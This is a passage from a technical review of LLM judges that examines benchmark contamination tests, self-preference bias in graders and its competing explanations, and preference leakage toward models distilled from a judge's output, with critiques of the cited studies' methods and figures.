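The 20-point drop may overstate the benefit of contamination, because the new benchmark is also harder. In most categories, a grader must pick the correct response from four instead of two, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. This change could account for much of the drop. If a model ranks a correct answer above any one wrong answer 93.8% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will rank the correct answer above three wrong ones 82.5% of the time. Errors on the same prompt probably tend to occur together,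 which would make the effect of the format change smaller.

The new benchmark also tests different skills. The original 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 75.8 overall, but only 40.3 on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. It scores 93.2 on detecting off-topic answers, close to its average on the old benchmark. The off-topic category also uses previously unreleased prompts, so new prompts alone don't guarantee a low score.

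The two Skywork versions allow a more direct check, because if contamination had caused the drop, the original model should have lost more than the one trained on cleaned data. The original fell 18 points, from 93.8 to 75.8. The model labeled v0.2, the version number Liu and colleagues gave their cleaned dataset, scores 75.3, which is 19 points below the 94.3 they reported for the retrained model. This one pair of models gives no sign that the overlap explains the drop.

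### Published labels for search results

Search researchers have worried about memorized labels for longer than most other researchers. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, publishes sets of queries and documents with trained assessors' judgments of which documents are relevant. Researchers now use LLMs to judge relevance too, and test them against the TREC labels. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) raises the concern that these labels may leak into pretraining data.

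The simplest test is to ask a model for the labels. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) used a TREC collection from 2004 with 250 topics and about 311,000 judgments. In early tests, without the later grading prompts, the model could not reproduce the documents or the labels more accurately than chance. The comparison with chance matters because assessors had marked 94% of the documents "not relevant", so a model could score 94% by always giving that answer. The result suggests that the model could not recite the collection on request, but it might still recall a label when a prompt shows it the query and the document together.

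Frequent mistakes are also evidence that a judge isn't relying entirely on memorized labels. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters on TREC labels from 2019 and 2020. Asked to call each passage relevant or not relevant, the models disagreed with the assessors on 25% to 46% of passages. Most of the mistakes were too generous. Qwen, for example, overrated 23% of the 2020 passages and underrated 3%. The models can't have been repeating the official labels on the passages they got wrong, but they might have recalled some of the labels they matched.

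Another test compares items from before and after the judge's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) used 1,000 judgments from TREC-8, a 1999 collection, and 1,000 from a 2021 collection. The main training data for its GPT-3.5 judge ended in June 2021, before the newer collection was created, so GPT-3.5 could have memorized the TREC-8 labels but not the newer ones. A higher score on TREC-8 would fit memorization, but the collections also differ in other ways, and one may be easier to judge.

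*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, cites drops in performance after training cutoffs as evidence of contamination. This evidence is more convincing when researchers compare models with different cutoffs. Suppose judge A's training data end in 2022 and judge B's in 2025. Both agree with people about 80% of the time on labels published in 2020. On labels published in 2024, A drops to 70% and B to 77%. B could have trained on both sets, so its 3-point drop is a rough estimate of how much harder the newer items are. The other 7 points of A's drop may come from A not having trained on the 2024 labels, or from its training data lacking information about recent events, which can have a similar effect.

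Using new test items avoids the problem of memorized labels. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* describes an evaluation whose organizers released the test topics only a few weeks before the deadline, which left little time for the topics to enter a model's training data.

### Asking judges to continue an essay

A continuation probe gives a model the start of a document and checks whether it can write the rest from memory. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used this test in an audit of twelve LLM judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The judges graded 977 student essays in Portuguese, written as practice for Brazil's national high-school exam, and 1,400 in English from a set that has been public since 2012.

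The probe had five steps:

1. Select 50 essays from each set, all at least 220 words long.
2. Give the judge the first 150 words and ask it to continue, with the sampling temperature at zero so that it writes its most likely text.
3. Compare its continuation with the real one by finding the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between.
4. Repeat the procedure on synthetic essays generated after every judge's training period, which no judge could have memorized.
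5. Flag a judge on an essay set if its overlap with the real essays is more than three standard deviations above its overlap with the synthetic ones.

The synthetic essays are necessary because student essays are predictable enough that two unrelated ones on the same topic will share many words in a similar order. Sunkavalli fixed the rule for flagging a judge before collecting the main data, so he could not adjust it to suit the results.

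None of the eleven judges audited exceeded the threshold on either set. The audit left out Claude Sonnet 4 because the provider had withdrawn access before the probes began, but the study kept the model's earlier scores.

Sunkavalli describes this as an absence of detectable verbatim memorization and calls continuation probes weak detectors. If a judge had memorized one essay in every hundred, a sample of 50 would have a 61% chance of containing none of them. A model might also remember an essay's argument without its exact wording.

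The probe also tests whether the model remembers the essay, but the main danger to the audit is that the model remembers the official score. A model might associate a few distinctive phrases with a high score even if it can't write the essay's next paragraph.

The judges may have recalled a few official scores, but memory can't explain most of their grades. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' average scores differed from the human average by between 23 and 189 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than the human graders. Their correlations with the human scores were only 0.47 to 0.56. On three of the four groups of English essays, even the best judge matched a trained rater less closely than a second human rater did. Judges that were reciting official scores would have matched them much more closely.

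### Rewording familiar items

If a judge has memorized an item's wording, rewording the item might remove the judge's advantage. A researcher can reword a set of items without changing their meaning, have the judge grade both versions, and check whether it is less accurate on the reworded ones. Unlike an n-gram search, this doesn't require access to the training data.

The experiment by Chai and colleagues shows how the test can miss contamination. Training on paraphrases raised Mistral's TruthfulQA score to 97.1%, nearly the same as training on exact copies. The model had learned answers that carried over to different wording, so a steady score on reworded items is weak evidence that a model hasn't trained on them. Other tests look for matching text or measure perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts each word. An unusually low perplexity can show that a passage is familiar,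 but *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* warns that both methods are limited when the leaked copy is a paraphrase.

The test can also give a false alarm, because rewording changes a judge's grades for reasons other than memorization. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite search passages and kept only the versions that it confirmed had the same meaning. All four judges gave lower relevance grades to summarized passages. Switching between the active and passive voice had nearly the same effect in both directions. Someone using the summaries to test for contamination might have mistaken a tendency to grade short passages lower for evidence of memorization. A fair test would also reword items that the judge can't have trained on, and count only the extra change in grades on items it may have trained on.

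### Checking whether a model repeats corrected errors

Published labels that experts later corrected allow a more specific test for memorization. A model that memorized the old label should keep giving it, while a model that works out the answer should tend to give the new one, which it can't have memorized if the correction came after its training.

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to a task in which a model picks a word's meaning in context from a list of dictionary senses. In one example sentence, American companies buy stakes in two of ten "auctioned fields". The published label for "fields" was enclosed farmland, and the corrected label is an area with something valuable underground, such as oil. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 all chose the corrected sense.

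Three professional lexicographers separately reviewed 363 of the benchmark's 4,917 items without being told the published labels. A label changed only if at least two of them agreed on a new sense. The review corrected 211 labels and removed 56 items. The researchers then scored the models' existing answers against both sets of labels. On the 211 corrected items, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers were marked wrong under the old labels and right under the new ones, and 5 were the reverse. For Claude Fable 5, the counts were 177 and 17.

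Philippov and colleagues conclude that the models weren't simply repeating the public labels. But the GPT-5.5 result is much less informative than it looks, because the lexicographers reviewed an item only if at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants had already disagreed with its published label. This selection nearly guaranteed that GPT-5.5 would rarely give the old label on the corrected items. If GPT-5.5 had memorized a wrong label and consistently repeated it, the item would not have reached the lexicographers.

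The result for Claude Fable 5 is stronger because the model played no part in the selection and was released after it. But on the hardest items, the leading models agreed with one another much more than with the lexicographers. If several models had memorized the same wrong label, GPT-5.5 would probably have been among them, and the item would again have gone unreviewed.

Giving an old, wrong label doesn't prove memorization either. BEM and ConSeC, two older systems that learned the task from a different set of texts, each gave the old label on 79 of the 211 corrected items. They had probably learned the same habits as the original annotators, or made the same natural mistakes. In one case, all three leading models made the same error as the published label. They read "negotiation" in "negotiation text" as a discussion, while the lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating. The models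 could have remembered the label or misread the phrase in a plausible way.

The labels most likely to reveal memorization may be among the 4,554 items that nobody reviewed. Philippov and colleagues tested these items with five model families that had not helped choose items for review, and all five rejected the published label on only 16 of them. That could mean few errors remain, but models that had memorized the same labels would also rarely reject them. A blind review of a random sample could find wrong labels that all the models repeat.

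## Preference for the grader's own writing and for familiar text

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve high marks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer questions from doctors and then rank all the answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones. That could be favoritism, but Opus also came first in 69.3% of all the judges' rankings.

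The cause of self-preference matters as well as its size. A judge that favors only its own writing is biased mainly when it grades its own output, but one that favors any familiar text might also overrate passages it memorized from other authors.

### Separating bias from quality

Researchers can measure self-preference by comparing a judge's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts of other judges. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which it calls gold judges. It defines bias as the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself, minus the share that the gold judges award to it. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. The much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B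 chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the gold judges did.

This method depends on the quality of the gold judges, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons in one check. The gold judges may also share some of the tested judge's preferences, and the method would then miss that part of the bias.

Tasks with checkable answers don't need gold judges. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and then compared the verdicts with the real test results. They looked only at failed tests, where a verdict of "pass" is always too generous, and calculated this ratio for each judge:

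self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38.0%. It wrongly passed an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio was about 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures, but it passed 22.3% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio was 1.7. The ratios were much lower on IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas. They ranged from 0.98 to 1.47 across twelve judges.

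GPT-5's ratio is high partly because a strong programmer's remaining bugs tend to be subtle, so any judge would miss more of them. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Subtle bugs seem to explain a good deal of the original figure, but not all of it. Repeated misunderstandings may explain some of the rest. A model that misreads a problem may write the wrong program and then approve it because it misreads the problem again. It would also wrongly approve any other program based on the same misreading.

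A judge that can't solve a question often can't tell a good answer from a bad one either, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced that answer with an equally wrong or inferior one from another model. This should remove any self-preference but leave the judge's general uncertainty.

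In one test by Roytburg and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of being better. The figure was 6.8 points lower for other models' inferior answers, and the researchers could attribute only that difference to self-preference. For Gemma 2 9B, the same control left 22.9 of 43.5 points. When they applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

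Another way to control for quality is to have several judges grade the same answer. If an answer's author ranks it second and seven other judges rank it fifth on average, the answer's quality can't explain the gap, because they all graded the same text. The gap could still reflect different standards for a good answer rather than self-preference. Ansari and colleagues used this method for their main measure.

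### Two explanations from 2024

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from text by other models or by people. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two stronger models.

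Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices overall, which could strengthen both tendencies in a model that already had them.

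The researchers also labeled the summaries with their authors' names and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels had no clear effect with the other dataset or with Llama 2.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a different explanation. They started from a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies from two models. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's reply, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges they tested.

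Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges simply favor text they find predictable. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p_i is the probability it gave to the i-th token that actually appears in a text of N tokens, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i)

A model has a perplexity of 2 on a text if it gives every token a probability of one half, and a perplexity of 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity because the model chose tokens to which it gave high probability.

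Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by the difference in their perplexity and checked how often each judge chose the first reply. Most of the judges favored the more predictable, lower-perplexity reply, and four of the six favored it more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity difference, four of the six chose their own replies about as often as other models' replies. The researchers concluded that self-preference exists because judges prefer familiar text, and their own text is especially familiar.

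The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they couldn't directly test their explanation on the judge with the strongest bias. One of the six other judges also fits the explanation poorly. Oasst-pythia-12b, an early open model, favored predictable text more than people did, and its own replies were more predictable to it than those of other models, but it slightly underrated its own replies.

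The perplexity account, unlike the recognition account, implies that a judge would favor text it was trained on even if someone else wrote it. Training lowers a model's perplexity on its training text, and memorization lowers it much further. Suppose a judge has memorized a stranger's essay and gives each token an average probability of about 90%. Its perplexity on that essay is about 1.1, while its perplexity on an equally good essay that it has never processed might be 8. A judge that rewards low perplexity would prefer the memorized essay, even if it could tell that it had written neither. It might also favor models trained on its own output, since they tend to write in ways it can predict. Relatedly, Wataoka and colleagues suggest that a model probably encountered high-perplexity text only rarely in training.

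### Testing the explanations

If predictability fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own outputs and those of other models alike when it found them equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open-weight judges. For each judge, they sorted the outputs of twelve models into four equal groups by perplexity and calculated the self-preference ratio within each group. In the most predictable group, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on the medical-advice benchmark HealthBench, and 0.94 on IFEval. The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable figures.

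The LiveCodeBench result suggests that perplexity alone can't explain self-preference in code. It is not conclusive, because the most predictable quarter of the outputs still varies in predictability, and a judge's own programs may be the most predictable ones in that quarter. The margin of error is also wide, from 1.10 to 2.61. On the other two benchmarks, so little self-preference remained that the results are only weak evidence against the perplexity explanation.

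Pombal and colleagues also asked each judge whether it had written each output, then split the judge's own outputs by its answer.

| Benchmark | Ratio when the judge recognized its output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On LiveCodeBench, the judges overrated the programs they recognized as their own and were stricter than usual with the ones they didn't. This fits the recognition account well, but a judge might instead identify a program as its own because it looks correct, and pass it for the same reason. On IFEval, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

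*Who Judges Matters*, by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), gives the perplexity account more support. No judge graded its own outputs, but the judges compared answers from their own model family with answers from other families. Their perplexity was about 2 on answers from their own family and about 4 on the rest. Awuni and colleagues estimated how much a shared family raised an answer's chance of winning, controlling for quality, style and length. When they also controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the estimate fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

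Awuni and colleagues warn that this does not prove predictability causes 61% of the bias. Shared training might make an answer both easier for a judge to predict and closer to what the judge rates highly. They also measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer. A more direct test would vary how predictable answers are without changing their quality.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested judges on material they had not written. They gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence story ideas and asked each to pick the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told who had made them. Every selection drew on the same pre-written sentences, so the models could not recognize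 their own writing style. Their choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 4.88 for its own selections and 3.79 for the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. This left an advantage of 0.18 points for a judge's own selections, which fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. They also found no significant self-preference when they instead kept all ten judges but let the effect differ between judges.

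Chae and colleagues consider this evidence against the familiarity account, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But they didn't measure perplexity, and the sentences were in random order. A judge may also like a set of story ideas without finding the sentences any easier to predict. The experiment shows that self-preference can disappear when there is no writing style to respond to, which we would expect under either account. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite competing answers in a shared style, the excess preference of Llama 3.1 8B's base version for its own answers fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

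In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, then labeled each one, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, regardless of who had made the selection. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for those labeled as another model's. In a smaller replication with research proposals, the "own" label also raised overall scores but lowered scores for feasibility.

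The experiment shows that supplying information about authorship can change a grade, but not that judges use such information when nobody supplies it, as the recognition account requires. Neither account has a decisive test yet. They are hard to separate because the features that make a model's writing recognizable also tend to make it predictable to that model.

### Different measures, different verdicts

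The study by Ansari and colleagues tests much newer models than the 2024 papers. Its main dataset has 620 questions that practicing US physicians submitted to a medical search service. Eight models answered each question, and the same eight then scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked all the answers. They received the answers in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them.

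The table compares three measures of self-preference. Rank bias is how many places higher a judge ranked its own answer than the other seven judges did on average. Score bias is the same comparison in points. The win rate is the share of competing answers that the judge ranked below its own.

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (points) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
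| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the panel did, by an average of 1.22 places. Other measures often give different results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. That can happen when a judge gives low scores to all answers. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked and scored its own answers higher than the other judges did, but counting only wins makes this preference look small because its answers were among the weakest in the group.

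Rank bias has its own limitation, because no answer can rank above first place. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its rank bias of 0.97 was close to the maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol could have a much higher rank bias because the other judges ranked its answers at about 4.7, while it ranked them at about 1.7. The table therefore can't show that Sol is three times as biased as Opus.

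The average bias was almost the same, at 1.26 places, when the judges ranked 100 of the questions without the five criteria. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, in a separate test with simulated doctor-patient consultations. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review of the answers, so it is unclear whether the judges or their critics are closer to the truth. If Sol's answers use clinical reasoning that only Sol rates highly, Sol will show a large rank bias even where that reasoning is right.

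Ansari and colleagues also repeated the ranking for 200 questions with each answer labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, whereas the labels in the experiment by Chae and colleagues had a clear effect in the judges' favor. The difference might arise because Chae and colleagues told a judge directly that a selection was its own, while a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" helps a judge identify its own answer only if the judge can connect the name with itself. Names might also affect rankings through reputation, but if a famous name raised an answer's rank with every judge, the gap between the rank its author gave it and the rank the other judges gave it wouldn't grow.

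### Memorized text by other authors

Nobody appears to have shown that LLM judges give higher grades to memorized text that others wrote. The perplexity account predicts that they would, but the studies above tested model outputs, not passages the judges were known to have memorized. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues studied became more confident about familiar pairs, but they had trained on the human labels as well as the text.

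The closest published result is in *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (de Wynter, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which examined texts written by nine language models and found memorized material in 80.0% of them. The texts with the most memorized material were also more likely to count as high quality, meaning they had fewer faults such as false statements, bad logic or drifting off topic. This result doesn't show how a judge would grade text it had memorized. Copied passages may also actually be better, since a model that repeats a published paragraph has less chance to make a logical error.

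A controlled experiment could test whether familiarity alone raises an answer's grade. Researchers could collect pairs of human-written answers that people rate equally, then fine-tune a judge on one randomly chosen answer from each pair, with no grades attached. If the fine-tuned judge then chose the familiar answers more often than an untouched copy did, familiarity would explain the difference. Showing the judge some answers once and others ten times during training would test whether the effect grows as perplexity falls.

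## Bias toward models trained on the grader's output

A judge can favor answers from a model that learned from the judge's writing, even if the judge neither wrote those answers nor trained on them. In distillation, a student model picks up its teacher's habits, such as opening with a one-line summary or putting everything in lists. If the teacher later grades the student, it may reward those habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this bias in *Preference Leakage*.

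Preference leakage can raise the grades of many models at once, and outsiders may not know which ones, whereas self-preference distorts a ranking only when the judge is one of the models being ranked. Li and colleagues looked at three popular tests that used GPT-4 as the judge (AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench) and found that all three included models trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna and Alpaca.

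### Three teachers and six students

The researchers took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They then trained two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples. They used plain pretrained versions of both models because a chat version might already have learned from some other model's answers.

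Pairs of students with the same base model then answered the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0 and the 500 harder questions of Arena-Hard. All three teachers judged every pair of responses, which controls for their quality.

The Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini had these results on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Judge | Wins for GPT-4o's student | Wins for Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
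| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Li and colleagues turn such results into a preference leakage score in four steps:

1. Average each student's win rate across the two judges. This gives 45.95% for GPT-4o's student and 54.05% for Gemini's.
2. Find how far the student's own teacher exceeds that average. Here the excess is 9.15 points for both.
3. Divide each excess by the student's average. The results are 19.9% and 16.9%.
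4. Average the two, which gives a score of 18.4%.

When two students are evenly matched and the judges can't declare ties, the score roughly equals the gap between the judges' verdicts in percentage points, which is 18.3 here. The formula in the first version of the paper swapped the judge and the student, so it would have averaged one judge's ratings of two students. The formula in the version that Li and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, matches the steps above.

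| Teachers compared | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The two pairs that include Gemini show clear leakage, but the pair of GPT-4o and Llama shows almost none. When Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher, its average scores with GPT-4o and Gemini were between 10.4% and 14.8%. With Llama, they were −3.5% for the Mistral students and 0.9% for the Qwen students.

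Li and colleagues reported the negative score in the table as −6.7% in the first version of their paper. The raw win rates in that version give −1.5%, so the later figure seems to correct an arithmetic error.

Those win rates also help explain why scores tend to be higher on Arena-Hard, which allows ties. The score counts only outright wins, so ties make the averages in step 3 smaller and the score larger. If each tie counts as half a win, the Arena-Hard score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini falls from 28.7% to 17.7%, slightly below their AlpacaEval score. For the Qwen students, it falls from 37.1% to 25.6%. Arena-Hard's questions are also harder, which Li and colleagues suggest may be why its scores are higher.

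A very weak student can also inflate the leakage score. The Mistral student trained on Llama's output won only 14.6% of its Arena-Hard comparisons with Gemini's student when Llama judged, and 9.2% when Gemini judged. The win rates under the two judges differed by 5.4 points for Llama's student and 4 points for Gemini's, yet the leakage score was 13.1%.

### Comparing the judges with people

The score shows that two judges disagree in the direction expected from leakage, but not which one is biased. To find out, the researchers had three people compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and used the majority choice. The table shows how often people and each judge preferred the first student in each pair.

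| Comparison | People | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's student over Gemini's | 53.0% | 58.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o's student over Llama's | 62.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini's student over Llama's | 64.0% | 54.0% | 82.9% | 61.0% |

Gemini favored its own student over GPT-4o's by 12.8 points more than people did, and over Llama's by 18.9 points more. GPT-4o favored its own student by 5 to 6 points more than people did, but with only 100 questions that difference could be chance. Llama rated its own student 3 points higher than people did in one comparison and 10 points lower in the other. Most of the evidence of favoritism in this sample therefore comes from Gemini.

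But judges also disagreed with people when their own students weren't competing. Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student over Llama's student 14.2 points more often than people did, and GPT-4o preferred Gemini's student over Llama's student 10 points less often than people did. Leakage can't directly explain either gap. Gemini preferred its own student over GPT-4o's 12.8 points more often than people did, which is less than the 14.2-point gap, but its 18.9-point excess against Llama's student is larger than both gaps.

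The first version of the paper proposed that the scores between GPT-4o and Llama are low because GPT-4 models already favor Llama models, and Llama's students inherit this advantage. In older MT-Bench data, GPT-4 picked Llama 2 over several other models in 79.5% of comparisons, and people did so in 73.6%. But people also declared more ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the figures are 80.4% for GPT-4 and 78.0% for people, which leaves little advantage for Llama's students to inherit.

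### Closer relatives and more training data

For their follow-up tests, Li and colleagues used only the Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini. They first varied how closely each judge was related to the model that wrote those answers.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
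| Writer had learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 8.9% |
| Older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral student that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote new answers, and a fresh copy of Mistral trained on those. Each original teacher still favored the model descended from it almost as strongly. A developer who never trains on GPT-4o's output could therefore still benefit from its bias by training on answers from a model that did.

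The drop for older judges may have occurred partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker models, not only because they are more distantly related. Weaker judges make more random errors, which pull every win rate toward 50% and shrink the score even if the judge's preference is just as strong.

The training method made a larger difference. Supervised fine-tuning gave the 23.6% score, while direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, gave 5.2%. In the DPO test, the students first learned from human-written answers, then from GPT-4o's or Gemini's labels of which of two responses was better, so they learned a teacher's preferences without directly imitating its writing. Putting four of a teacher's answers in the prompt without changing the student's weights gave a score of −2.7%.

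Small differences between these scores mean little, because the scores depend on how the judge is instructed. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, rewriting the judges' instructions raised the Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7% and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 18.4% to 16.5%. The gap between 23.6% and 5.2% is probably too large for such a change to explain.

Diluting the teacher's answers reduces leakage but doesn't reliably remove it. Li and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and replaced part of it with human-written answers or answers from a mixture of other models. The leakage score rose roughly in proportion as the teacher's share rose from 10% to 100%, and they found no threshold below which the bias disappeared.

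The ICLR version also reversed a claim about the student's size. The first version concluded that larger students leak more, because the 14-billion-parameter Qwen students had higher scores than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral ones, but those students also came from different model families. When the researchers tested several sizes within one family, smaller students generally had modestly higher scores. The average was 26.8% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 student and 23.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up surface features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting.

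### Style without recognition

To test whether the bias depends on surface features, the researchers had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers before they were judged. One rewrite removed distinctive style, another removed formatting, and a third changed the wording, all while keeping the meaning. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% with distinctive style removed, 9.8% with formatting removed, and 11.2% with new wording. For the students of Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5%, and 18.2%, respectively.

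These results support the style explanation, but part of the drop may come from the rewriting itself. Any answer that Qwen3 8B rewrites takes on some of Qwen's style and may lose some of its original strengths, which makes the two students more alike. A rewrite that left style, formatting and wording largely intact would have shown how much of the drop to expect from rewriting alone.

The judges favored responses from models trained on their output, but did not seem to recognize them. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether a response came from such a model and, in a second test, which of two responses did. Guessing would be right half the time.

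| Judge | Correct on single responses | Correct on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.8% | 29.8% |

The students' answers were nevertheless easy to tell apart. A small classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model, was trained on 80% of the responses and identified which of three students wrote each remaining one with 82.4% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. The answers therefore contain clear traces of their teachers, and a judge may respond to these traces without being able to name their source. Llama's 29.8% might even mean that it could distinguish the texts but attributed them to the wrong teacher.

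Explanations that imply a conscious motive, such as loyalty to one's own students, therefore fit the evidence poorly. The perplexity account of self-preference fits better because it doesn't require the judge to identify the author. This is still a guess, since Li and colleagues did not measure perplexity.

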